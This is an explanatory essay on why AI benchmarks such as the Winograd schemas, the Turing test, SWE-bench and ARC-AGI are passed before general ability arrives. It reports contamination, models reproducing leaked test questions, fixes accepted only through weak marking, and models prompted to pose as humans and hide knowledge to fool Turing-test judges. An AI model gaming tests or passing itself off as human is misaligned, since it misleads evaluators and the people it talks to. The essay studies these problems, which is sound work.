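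He tried to rule out several shortcuts. In one rejected pair, women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". A machine could solve it just by knowing that pills cannot be pregnant. In another, a racing car passed a school bus because it was going so "fast" or so "slow". A machine could exploit the fact that "racing car" and "fast" often appear together in text. The testers also planned to use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" would then have a 50% chance of being right, because it gives the same answer to both sentences and that answer is correct for only one. People score about 95%.

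Some researchers doubted from the start that success would mean much. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of puzzle without solving language understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student with enough resources could solve such puzzles, and it was a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, who built the first system that did much better than chance.

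Machines made no progress for several years. At the only competition, in 2016, six systems tried a set of related pronoun problems and the best got 58%. In 2018, systems based on Google's language model BERT did no better on a version of the puzzles than a program that always gave the most common answer. Then, on a standard set of 273 sentences, Kocijan's system scored 72.5% in May 2019 and one by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues scored 90.1% that November.

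The successful systems started as language models, which had learned patterns from very large amounts of text. Their developers then fine-tuned them by training them further on examples of the task. Sakaguchi and colleagues had about 44,000 pronoun puzzles for this, mostly written by online workers. Levesque's group had intended such puzzles for testing programs already said to understand pronouns, not for training them.

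Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences were too easy, because a machine could solve them from simple word associations. In one, the machine must decide whether a tree or a roof needs repairing after a storm, and it can pick the roof because people usually talk about repairing roofs. This flaw cannot explain much of the result, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%, far below 90%.

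In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues made a broader criticism, attributing the apparent progress to lenient scoring, remaining flaws in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from training data. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the Winograd Schema Challenge, concluded that machines had largely solved it without acquiring reliable common sense. Models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the correct explanation for it. A model might use the fact that large objects do not fit into small containers to resolve a pronoun, yet fail to use it when planning how to load a box. They wrote that they had wrongly assumed machines would need common sense to solve these puzzles, as people do.

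The collection was also too small to represent common sense as a whole. Davis wrote most of the schemas himself. He managed only about three an hour, because it is hard to find sentences that sound natural with either word. Only one schema involved reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs, and almost none drew on practical crafts such as knitting. A hundred questions are enough to distinguish a score of 50% from one of 95%, but too few to cover everything an ordinary adult knows about the world.

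Chess ratings had at least given a good date for the machine's victory, but these scores were a poor guide both to when machines would pass the test and to what passing would mean. In 2018 the results were flat and near chance, which gave forecasters no reason to expect success soon. By the end of 2019, scores had risen 17.6 points in six months, and extending that trend would have put machines at the human score of 95% within about two months. A forecaster who believed the test measured common sense would have concluded that machines were about to acquire it.

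### The Turing test

Levesque had hoped to replace the Turing test, which was already attracting programs built to fool judges. Turing expected interrogators to ask about subjects such as mathematics, chess and poetry, and he thought a machine would have to imitate people in almost any field to pass. But an interrogator has only a few minutes and may not ask about any of these subjects.

ELIZA, one of the earliest successful chatbots, was written by Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT in the 1960s. It looked for keywords and turned people's statements back into questions, like a psychotherapist. If someone wrote that they were unhappy, it could ask how long they had been unhappy, without any information about what unhappiness is. From 1991, the annual Loebner Prize rewarded the most humanlike programs. It limited what judges could talk about, and Legg and Hutter report that the best entrants concentrated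 on faking human weaknesses. They also mention a judge who mistook a woman for a machine because she seemed to know too much about Shakespeare.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test because Turing had mentioned a 70% rate of correct identification. But *Who are you?* (2026) explains that this figure was part of Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000. To pass the test, a machine had to deceive interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman would. Hernández-Orallo thought the publicity absurd, since the result was no better than earlier ones at the Loebner Prize.

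The strongest evidence that machines can now pass the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they had people question a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. This is harder for the machine than a conversation with one partner, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Older language models had failed this version, with interrogators identifying them more than 90% of the time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen added longer conversations.

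The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human who was questioned. The interrogator questioned a human and a machine for at most five minutes, then had to choose which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

Some models got only a basic prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included details of the game and recent news. Other models got a longer prompt that described a persona, a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. A score of 50% means they could not tell the two apart.

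| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona seemed human more often than the real people did. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention, and most interrogators identified it as a machine. They also repeated the experiment with online workers and 15-minute conversations. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators chose as the human 59% of the time. LLaMa scored 56% again and ELIZA 17%.

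The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's knowledge or reasoning ability, so the test must largely measure something else. In Jones and Bergen's records of the conversations, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their choices by citing the style of writing or the flow of the conversation. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes as a person would.

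Jones and Bergen do not think the persona invalidates the result, because every AI system needs some instructions and a language model with none would fail by revealing that it was an AI. They also argue that simple tricks are not enough, because a machine reaches 50% only if it seems more human than half of the people it competes with. These are good reasons to accept that the models passed, but weaker reasons to think that passing shows general intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems.

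*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a later test, held in Finnish, in which ChatGPT 5.2 rather than the researchers wrote the persona prompt. ChatGPT instructed itself to pose as a young Finn, use incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid lists. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The sample is small, so judges might do noticeably better than chance in a larger one. In 23 exchanges judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right only twice, because the model usually wrote the more colloquial answer.

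Machines can also fool people without writing exactly as people do. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of short written answers, one from a person and one from a model, and asked them to find the human answer. Their sensitivity, on a scale where 0 means guessing, fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. But a simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself, as a judge, scored about 2 on the sensitivity scale.

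A machine can pass the Turing test and still have large gaps in its abilities. GPT-5 passed the 15-minute version but fell far short of a well-educated adult on the ten-domain measure of Hendrycks and colleagues. That measure includes long-term memory, for example, which a short conversation with a stranger does not test.

Turing test scores would also have been a poor guide to dates. A forecaster who plotted ELIZA's 23% at the 1960s and GPT-4o's 21% at 2024 would have seen no progress in nearly sixty years, and human level would have seemed very far away. In 2025, GPT-4.5's score with a persona would have implied that machines had already reached it. Much of that jump came from the persona prompt. In an earlier test with a single conversation partner, people had judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time.

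In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, online workers facing ELIZA, a script from the 1960s, were right 73% of the time. That is within three points of the 70% Turing expected for machines decades later. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Few people would have expected an AI to be polite before polite chatbots became common.

### When the machine that passes is not narrow

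The language models that passed the pronoun puzzles and the Turing test came from much more general technology than Deep Blue did, so not every machine that passes a test early is as specialised as Deep Blue.

The 2019 pronoun systems fall in between. They were fine-tuned for one kind of puzzle, but the language models they were built on could be fine-tuned for many other tasks. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got about 88% of the same 273 sentences right with no special training on pronoun puzzles. Some of the sentences had been in its training data, but it scored only a few points lower on the rest. GPT-3 could also translate, summarise and answer questions. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the criticism by Elazar's group covered only systems trained for the task, and that language models might solve schemas on subjects missing from the original collection.

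GPT-4.5 resembled Deep Blue even less, because only its prompt was made for the Turing test. Without that prompt, the same model could write computer code or explain a tax form. UC San Diego quotes Bergen as saying that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. The models had to hide some of their knowledge, since showing too much could give them away. This was part of why GPT-4.5 needed a persona, whereas Eugene Goostman pretended to be a boy because it knew very little.

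A forecaster can learn something from how much of a machine was made for the test. In Deep Blue this included the chess chips, the rules for scoring positions and a library of opening moves, which left almost nothing useful for other tasks. The part of GPT-4.5 made for its test was about a page of instructions. Deep Blue's victory gave little reason to expect machines to improve soon at conversation or law. The language models' success was better evidence of wider progress, because the training that made them good at conversation had also made them good at many other tasks.

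But the Turing test result alone could not have shown this, because a much better Eugene Goostman might also have fooled 73% of interrogators.

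## Why does a single test fall before general ability arrives?

Chess, the pronoun puzzles and the Turing test may not be special cases. A simple argument suggests that machines will pass most tests before they have general ability:

1. A test contains only a small sample of the tasks that general ability would cover.
2. Some method does well on that sample without general ability.
3. Developers can find that method more cheaply than they can build general ability.
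4. Customers, investors and prize-givers reward developers for the score, however they got it.

If all of this is true, developers will usually find the narrow method first, and machines will reach human-level scores on the test before they reach human-level general ability. The gap between the two could be a month or fifty years, because the argument establishes only their order.

### When the premises hold

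Nearly every benchmark covers only a small sample of the work it is meant to represent. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether models can fix faults in real software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), its 500 problems come from 12 open-source projects, all in Python. Software engineers also use other languages, design new systems and work out what their clients want. But François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) calls a score a perfectly appropriate measure when the test covers everything anyone wants from the machine. A chess rating, for instance, is enough for someone who only wants a strong chess program.

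In principle, a machine without general ability could pass any test that considers only behaviour. Legg and Hutter describe an old objection to the Turing test, that a machine could converse by looking up its replies in an enormous table, and point out that it applies to all such tests. In practice, the table may be too large to build. An exam with 500 fixed questions needs only 500 entries, but nobody could build a table for every possible five-minute conversation. Hernández-Orallo therefore recommends using very large sets of problems, or sets that stay secret until the test.

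The premise that a specialised machine is cheaper to build than a general one is now the weakest. In 1997 building a chess machine was far cheaper than building general intelligence, which nobody knew how to do at any price. But GPT-3 did well on pronoun puzzles without special training because OpenAI had already paid for its broad training. Once a capable general model exists, trying it on a new test takes little work, while a specialised program might take months to write. Specialised training may still be the cheapest way to gain the last few points.

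Labs can gain publicity and money from high test scores. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes how a benchmark typically becomes a marketing figure and labs optimise until they hit the number. Its example is a set of puzzles with a million-dollar prize. Labs have less reason to optimise for tests that few people know about. Customers also discourage optimising for scores alone to some extent, because they notice when a model with high scores can't do their work.

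The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a machine with general ability would pass the test. A capable machine can fail if the test is faulty. When the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. One problem could be passed only by code that used a particular function name, which was not in the instructions. If nobody can solve the faulty problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and only a machine that had seen the answers could reach a forecaster's threshold of 95%.

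### Five ways to get the score

Programmers can work out how to solve a type of question and write the method into a program, as Thomas Evans did for geometric analogies. In Chollet's view, such a program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

A machine can make up for a lack of insight by searching through many possibilities quickly, as it did in chess. Draughts is a clearer example because Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved the game, producing a program that cannot lose but can only play draughts. Search works best when a programmer can list the possible moves and score the results, so it suits board games better than writing a letter of condolence.

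Sometimes the questions contain statistical clues that have little to do with the ability being tested. Chollet mentions image-recognition systems that rely on surface texture. A system that identifies cats by their fur could do very well on photographs and fail on a line drawing. The test-makers might never notice, because people recognise the cats in the same photographs by their shape.

Developers can also train a system on huge numbers of similar tasks. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players, though it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet argues that this kind of success requires very little ability to generalise. With unlimited practice data, a program could play any video game well by storing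 every situation from its practice with a good response to each, then looking up the closest match.

The last route is contamination, which is hard to separate from training on similar tasks. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data is not enough, because a model may have seen a reworded question or several partial clues to the answer. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the two leave different evidence. A model that has practised on similar tasks scores lower when testers modify the questions, while one that has trained on the test itself may write out test questions that were not in its prompt.

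### What modified questions reveal

Contamination has been widespread for years. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites earlier findings that OpenAI flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated when it evaluated GPT-3 in 2020, and that Meta found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2. These figures measure exposure, but they don't show how many points the models gained from it.

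Modified questions give a better idea of the gain. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment by Lo and Lo, who had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both losses were large, but each model kept more than four-fifths of its original score, so most of its skill carried over. Some of the loss may have come from the modified tasks being harder.

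The researchers found more direct signs of contamination in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges, though they were not in the instructions. Music textbooks give vocal ranges, so this could have been a good guess. But Schaeffer and Räuker had already found that Kimi K3.1 kept following hidden rules even after they edited the task to contradict those rules, which is much harder to explain as guesswork.

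The strongest evidence comes from base models, which developers have not yet trained to hold conversations. The researchers gave four of them questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote the next questions in the test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the coding problems in the HumanEval benchmark along with the official solutions, and copied a misspelling of "example". The researchers recalculated each model's average score, marking every leaked question as wrong.

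| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE fell from first place to last. This is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them beforehand. Still, the other three models show that a base model can score well with little or moderate leakage.

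Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found more reassuring results when they compared how 47 public models ranked on the original questions of four benchmarks and on reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect contamination. When they added models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, one fell 17 places on a mathematics benchmark. But the public models were older, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for models released in 2026.

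Their study also shows why a lower score on reworded questions does not prove contamination. On one benchmark, even the uncontaminated models lost about 21 points because the new wording made the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting the points lost by a Llama 2 model they treated as uncontaminated. Rewording can miss contamination too. Models trained on the reworded questions did not lose points on them, and only completely new questions revealed the contamination.

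A stable ranking does little to help a forecaster, who needs to know when scores will reach the human baseline. If contamination adds five points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but when scores are rising by ten points a year, the forecast date will be six months too early. Xiao and Cheng's method is not well suited to measuring this shared gain, because any contamination in their Llama 2 baseline would hide it.

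Tracking the best score at each date makes contamination a bigger problem, because the record may belong to the most contaminated model. Among the four base models, ERNIE had the highest score, 85.17, but after the adjustment a different model led with 78.55. Looking at the hardest questions separately may help. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, so much of an old benchmark's useful information is in the few questions that are still difficult.

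### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote his paper, thinks the underlying mistake is to treat skill as a sign of intelligence. Developers can buy skill at a task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

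skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. Chollet averages this over a stated range of tasks and gives more weight to the ones people value.

Skill is the level the system reaches. Priors are the part of the solution it has before it practises. Experience is the useful new information it receives during practice, and if it needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count as experience. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution is still missing from the starting system and the simplest program that handles the practice perfectly, taken together. It is zero when the test only repeats the practice.

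Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs. If H(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, then

priors = [H(solution) − H(solution, given the starting system)] / H(solution).

Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well has 1,000 characters, but a programmer who can reuse parts of the starting system needs only 800. The system's priors are then 0.2, the fraction saved. Suppose two systems with these priors reach the same skill at the game, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. Each system's intelligence on the task is this difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience. The quick learner needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The slow learner needs experience of 1.0, so it scores 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. On this task the quick learner is twice as intelligent. Deep Blue would score close to zero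 on chess, because its engineers built in nearly everything it needed and left almost nothing for it to learn.

The formula is hard to use because no program can calculate H in general and, as Chollet accepts, measuring prior knowledge fully is impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and listing those priors. This is especially hard for large language models. Their developers train them on trillions of words and rarely publish the data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it bears on a particular puzzle. A model that solves a puzzle after two examples may seem to learn quickly even if its training included thousands of similar ones.

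*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Forecasters object on more practical grounds that human level is a standard of performance and doesn't require efficiency. A machine that needed enormous amounts of training to learn every job could still do every job. Learning efficiency matters to a forecast because it affects how well a machine will do tasks nobody has trained it to do.

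### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people put pressure on it to control something. The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but Goodhart's is more precise because it identifies what breaks down. In AI, the regularity is that models with higher scores tend to have more ability. Developers put pressure on it when they choose training methods by their effect on the score.

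A simple model shows how this happens. Let a model's score S be the sum of its ability A and a part T that helps only on this test, all measured from the average. If A and T are independent and follow normal distributions, the ability to expect from a given score is

E[A | S] = S × var(A) / (var(A) + var(T)),

where var is the variance, a measure of how much something differs between models. If A and T vary equally, a model that scores 10 points above average has, on average, 5 points more ability. Now suppose some developers find new ways to raise T, until it varies nine times as much as A. The same 10 points then indicate only 1 point of ability, even though the questions haven't changed.

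Pressure to raise a test score also favours any answer the marking system accepts, even a wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter checks to about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes it examined. The scores of the top five coding agents fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Weak marking had therefore distorted the ranking of these agents, whereas contamination may have left the order of older models almost intact.

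Goodhart wrote only that regularities tend to collapse, and a weaker correlation can still be useful. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, similarly considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

### Are some tasks "AI-complete"?

Some researchers argue that certain tasks require general intelligence, so no machine could do them by specialising. They call these tasks AI-complete, by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a large class called NP. Similarly, a machine that could do an AI-complete task would have what it needs for the other central problems of AI. Mathematicians have proved that many problems are NP-complete, but nobody has a comparable proof for a task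 such as translation, so calling it AI-complete is a conjecture.

The argument that a task requires general knowledge can be persuasive. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that machines could not translate well without it. His example was "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen to realise that "pen" means a playpen.

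In 2018 Microsoft announced that a system built only for translation had matched professional translators on Chinese news, according to judges who rated one sentence at a time. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then found that judges preferred the human translations more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read single sentences. The specialised system had done well on a narrow test of translation, but not on the whole task.

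Machines have also passed tests of other abilities once thought to require general intelligence. Researchers often described computer vision as AI-complete, and in 2015 a Microsoft system made slightly fewer mistakes than a trained person on ImageNet, a test of naming objects in photographs, but it could not explain what was happening in the pictures. Unrestricted conversation was another common example, and machines have now passed a five-minute version. Chess, too, once seemed to require general intelligence. Chollet quotes Allen Newell's list of the abilities involved, which included planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, but Deep Blue managed with few of them.

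These results do not refute AI-completeness, because in most cases the machine passed a test of the task without being able to do the whole task. Bar-Hillel may have been right that a machine needs broad knowledge to translate any text it is given, and the language models that now translate long documents do have such knowledge. But AI-completeness helps a forecaster only if the test covers enough of the task to rule out a narrow method, and none of these tests did.

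### Have critics moved the goalposts?

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, complained that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Researchers call this reaction the AI effect. Chollet also quotes a writer named Reed, who said that people would think him very bright if he beat the world chess champion, yet they stop calling a machine intelligent once they know how it works.

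Chollet replies that the difference in treatment is reasonable. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play well must have learned it using a general ability that they could have used to learn something else. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers did the learning. He concludes that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

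The objection still has some force. If critics can decide after every success that the test never required intelligence, no result could count against their view that machines pass tests by specialising. A pass isn't itself evidence that a machine specialised, so critics need to say beforehand what else a machine with the ability should be able to do, and then check. Kocijan and colleagues had independent evidence of this kind for the pronoun puzzles, because models chose wrong explanations.

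Memorisation cannot account for most of the coding models' benchmark result. If the models had merely memorised the benchmark, their scores should have collapsed on the modified tasks, but the scores fell by 13 to 16 points and stayed above 60%.

Chollet published his definition of intelligence together with his own test, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Every puzzle is different, and a private set is hidden from the machines and their developers.

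## Can one test be built to resist specialised training?

Chollet's puzzles became the first version of ARC-AGI, the best-known attempt to build a test that machines cannot pass by specialising. Machines took about five years to pass it, far longer than they took with many leading benchmarks. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in March 2025 and a set of games in March 2026. By September 2026, machines had scored over 90% on all three.

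### From coloured grids to games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, none larger than 30 cells by 30. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, some green lines form closed loops, and the rule is to colour the inside of each loop yellow. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as what an object is and what "inside" means.

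ARC-AGI-2 has the same kind of grids, but its puzzles combine several rules. For example, a puzzle may contain a key in which each colour stands for a number of holes. The solver has to recognise the key, count the holes in some larger shapes, and colour the shapes to match. An average puzzle takes people about five minutes.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. In a game called ls20, the player steers a block through a maze to an exit. The exit opens only if the symbol the player carries matches the one shown at the exit. Moving over certain cells changes the carried symbol. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

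The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This applies Chollet's idea of measuring shared knowledge by program length.

Each version of ARC-AGI has held-out tests. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every hidden one, which gives developers plenty of practice material. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for a contest. The commercial models run on their companies' servers, so there is a small risk that the games used to test them will leak. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less.

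### Which people the machines compete with

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how 458 members of the public played the games at a testing centre in San Francisco to provide a human baseline. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and could try each game only once. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

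ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but that doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. In its results for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the older puzzles on similar grounds, since only two of nine testers solved some of them. The post adds that testers had limited time and earned a bonus for each solution, which encouraged them to skip hard puzzles. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a lack of effort.

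A machine's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

The human number of actions is roughly the median among people who finished the level. If people take 10 actions and a machine takes 100, the formula gives (10/100)², or 1%. In practice the machine would get zero, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping it after five times the human number of actions. A machine can earn up to 115% on a level for using fewer actions than people, but this cannot make up for levels it fails to finish. Later levels count for more, since machines sometimes pass the first by luck. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries. In a five-level game, the first level has a fifteenth of the weight and the last has a third.

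An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore depends on how many actions a machine takes as well as how many games it solves. A machine that finished every level with twice as many actions as people would score only 25%. Because the formula squares the ratio of human actions to machine actions, halving a machine's actions raises its score more the closer it already is to the human number. Going from ten times the human number to five times adds 3 points, while going from twice the human number to the same number adds 75. A machine that improved steadily would therefore score low for a long time and then rise suddenly.

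momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that the formula punishes below-human performance so heavily that it comes close to a yes-or-no test. The squaring does serve a purpose, because a machine that tries everything will sometimes stumble on the solution, and ARC Prize wants to give it little credit for that. But the choice of baseline makes the objection stronger. The median leaves out everyone who gave up, and in the game that only two people finished, the human figure for the heavily weighted last level comes from those two. A score of 100% means that a machine did as well as a typical successful player. The typical attempt at a public game did not succeed.

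ARC Prize at first used an even harder standard, the second-best of about ten players. It switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky run could set the standard for a whole level. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### How the scores rose

The first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles using program search, which tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until one reproduced all of a puzzle's examples. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report on a later contest, estimates that this kind of search could have reached 49% in 2020. If so, almost half the puzzles could be solved without the learning ability the test was meant to measure.

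Larger language models did not help much on ARC-AGI-1, because they tended to repeat patterns from their training. The record rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, when contestants began training their models further on each puzzle's examples just before answering. That December, OpenAI announced a breakthrough with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. By June 2026, a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 98.5%. Ten entries share that score in ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to November 2026, so the test no longer separates the best models.

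Machines' scores initially fell sharply on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2025 contest, which required entries to run cheaply and without the internet, a team from NVIDIA won with 24%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its system cost 20 cents per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records that the next two teams scored 16.5% and 12.6%. A year later the winning score was 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before. The winner was Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna. Commercial models had already reached 92.5% in July 2026, and they reached 95.8% by November.

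Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model choose which notes to keep. A provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI measured the 38.3% in the table itself, and Faisal reports the standard scores for the last three models.

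| Released in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

When GPT-5.6 came out, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. By December, they had done so with the providers' harnesses but not with the standard harness.

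### Which harness is fair?

The two columns of scores led to a public dispute in July. OpenAI complained that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and said the model did five times as well when it could keep that reasoning. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as the company reported them and their cost.

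That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, because people in the testing centre remembered what they had tried and why, and a machine that loses its reasoning between moves does not. Memory also seems to have mattered more than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum.

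The standard harness is still useful because it tests every company's model in the same way, but its scores should not be compared with scores from OpenAI's own settings. Many news reports, including TNW's, made this mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which made two months of progress look like 92 points. The gain was 55 points with the standard harness and about 62 with OpenAI's settings. A forecaster who plots each month's best score on one graph without checking the harness will count changes in the test conditions as progress in the models.

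### Evidence that machines specialised

Keeping puzzles secret stops a machine from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on millions of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a possible method in which a model generates new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After enough rounds, the model has practised on puzzles similar to almost any the hidden set could contain. ARC Prize believes this kind of training raised leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it.

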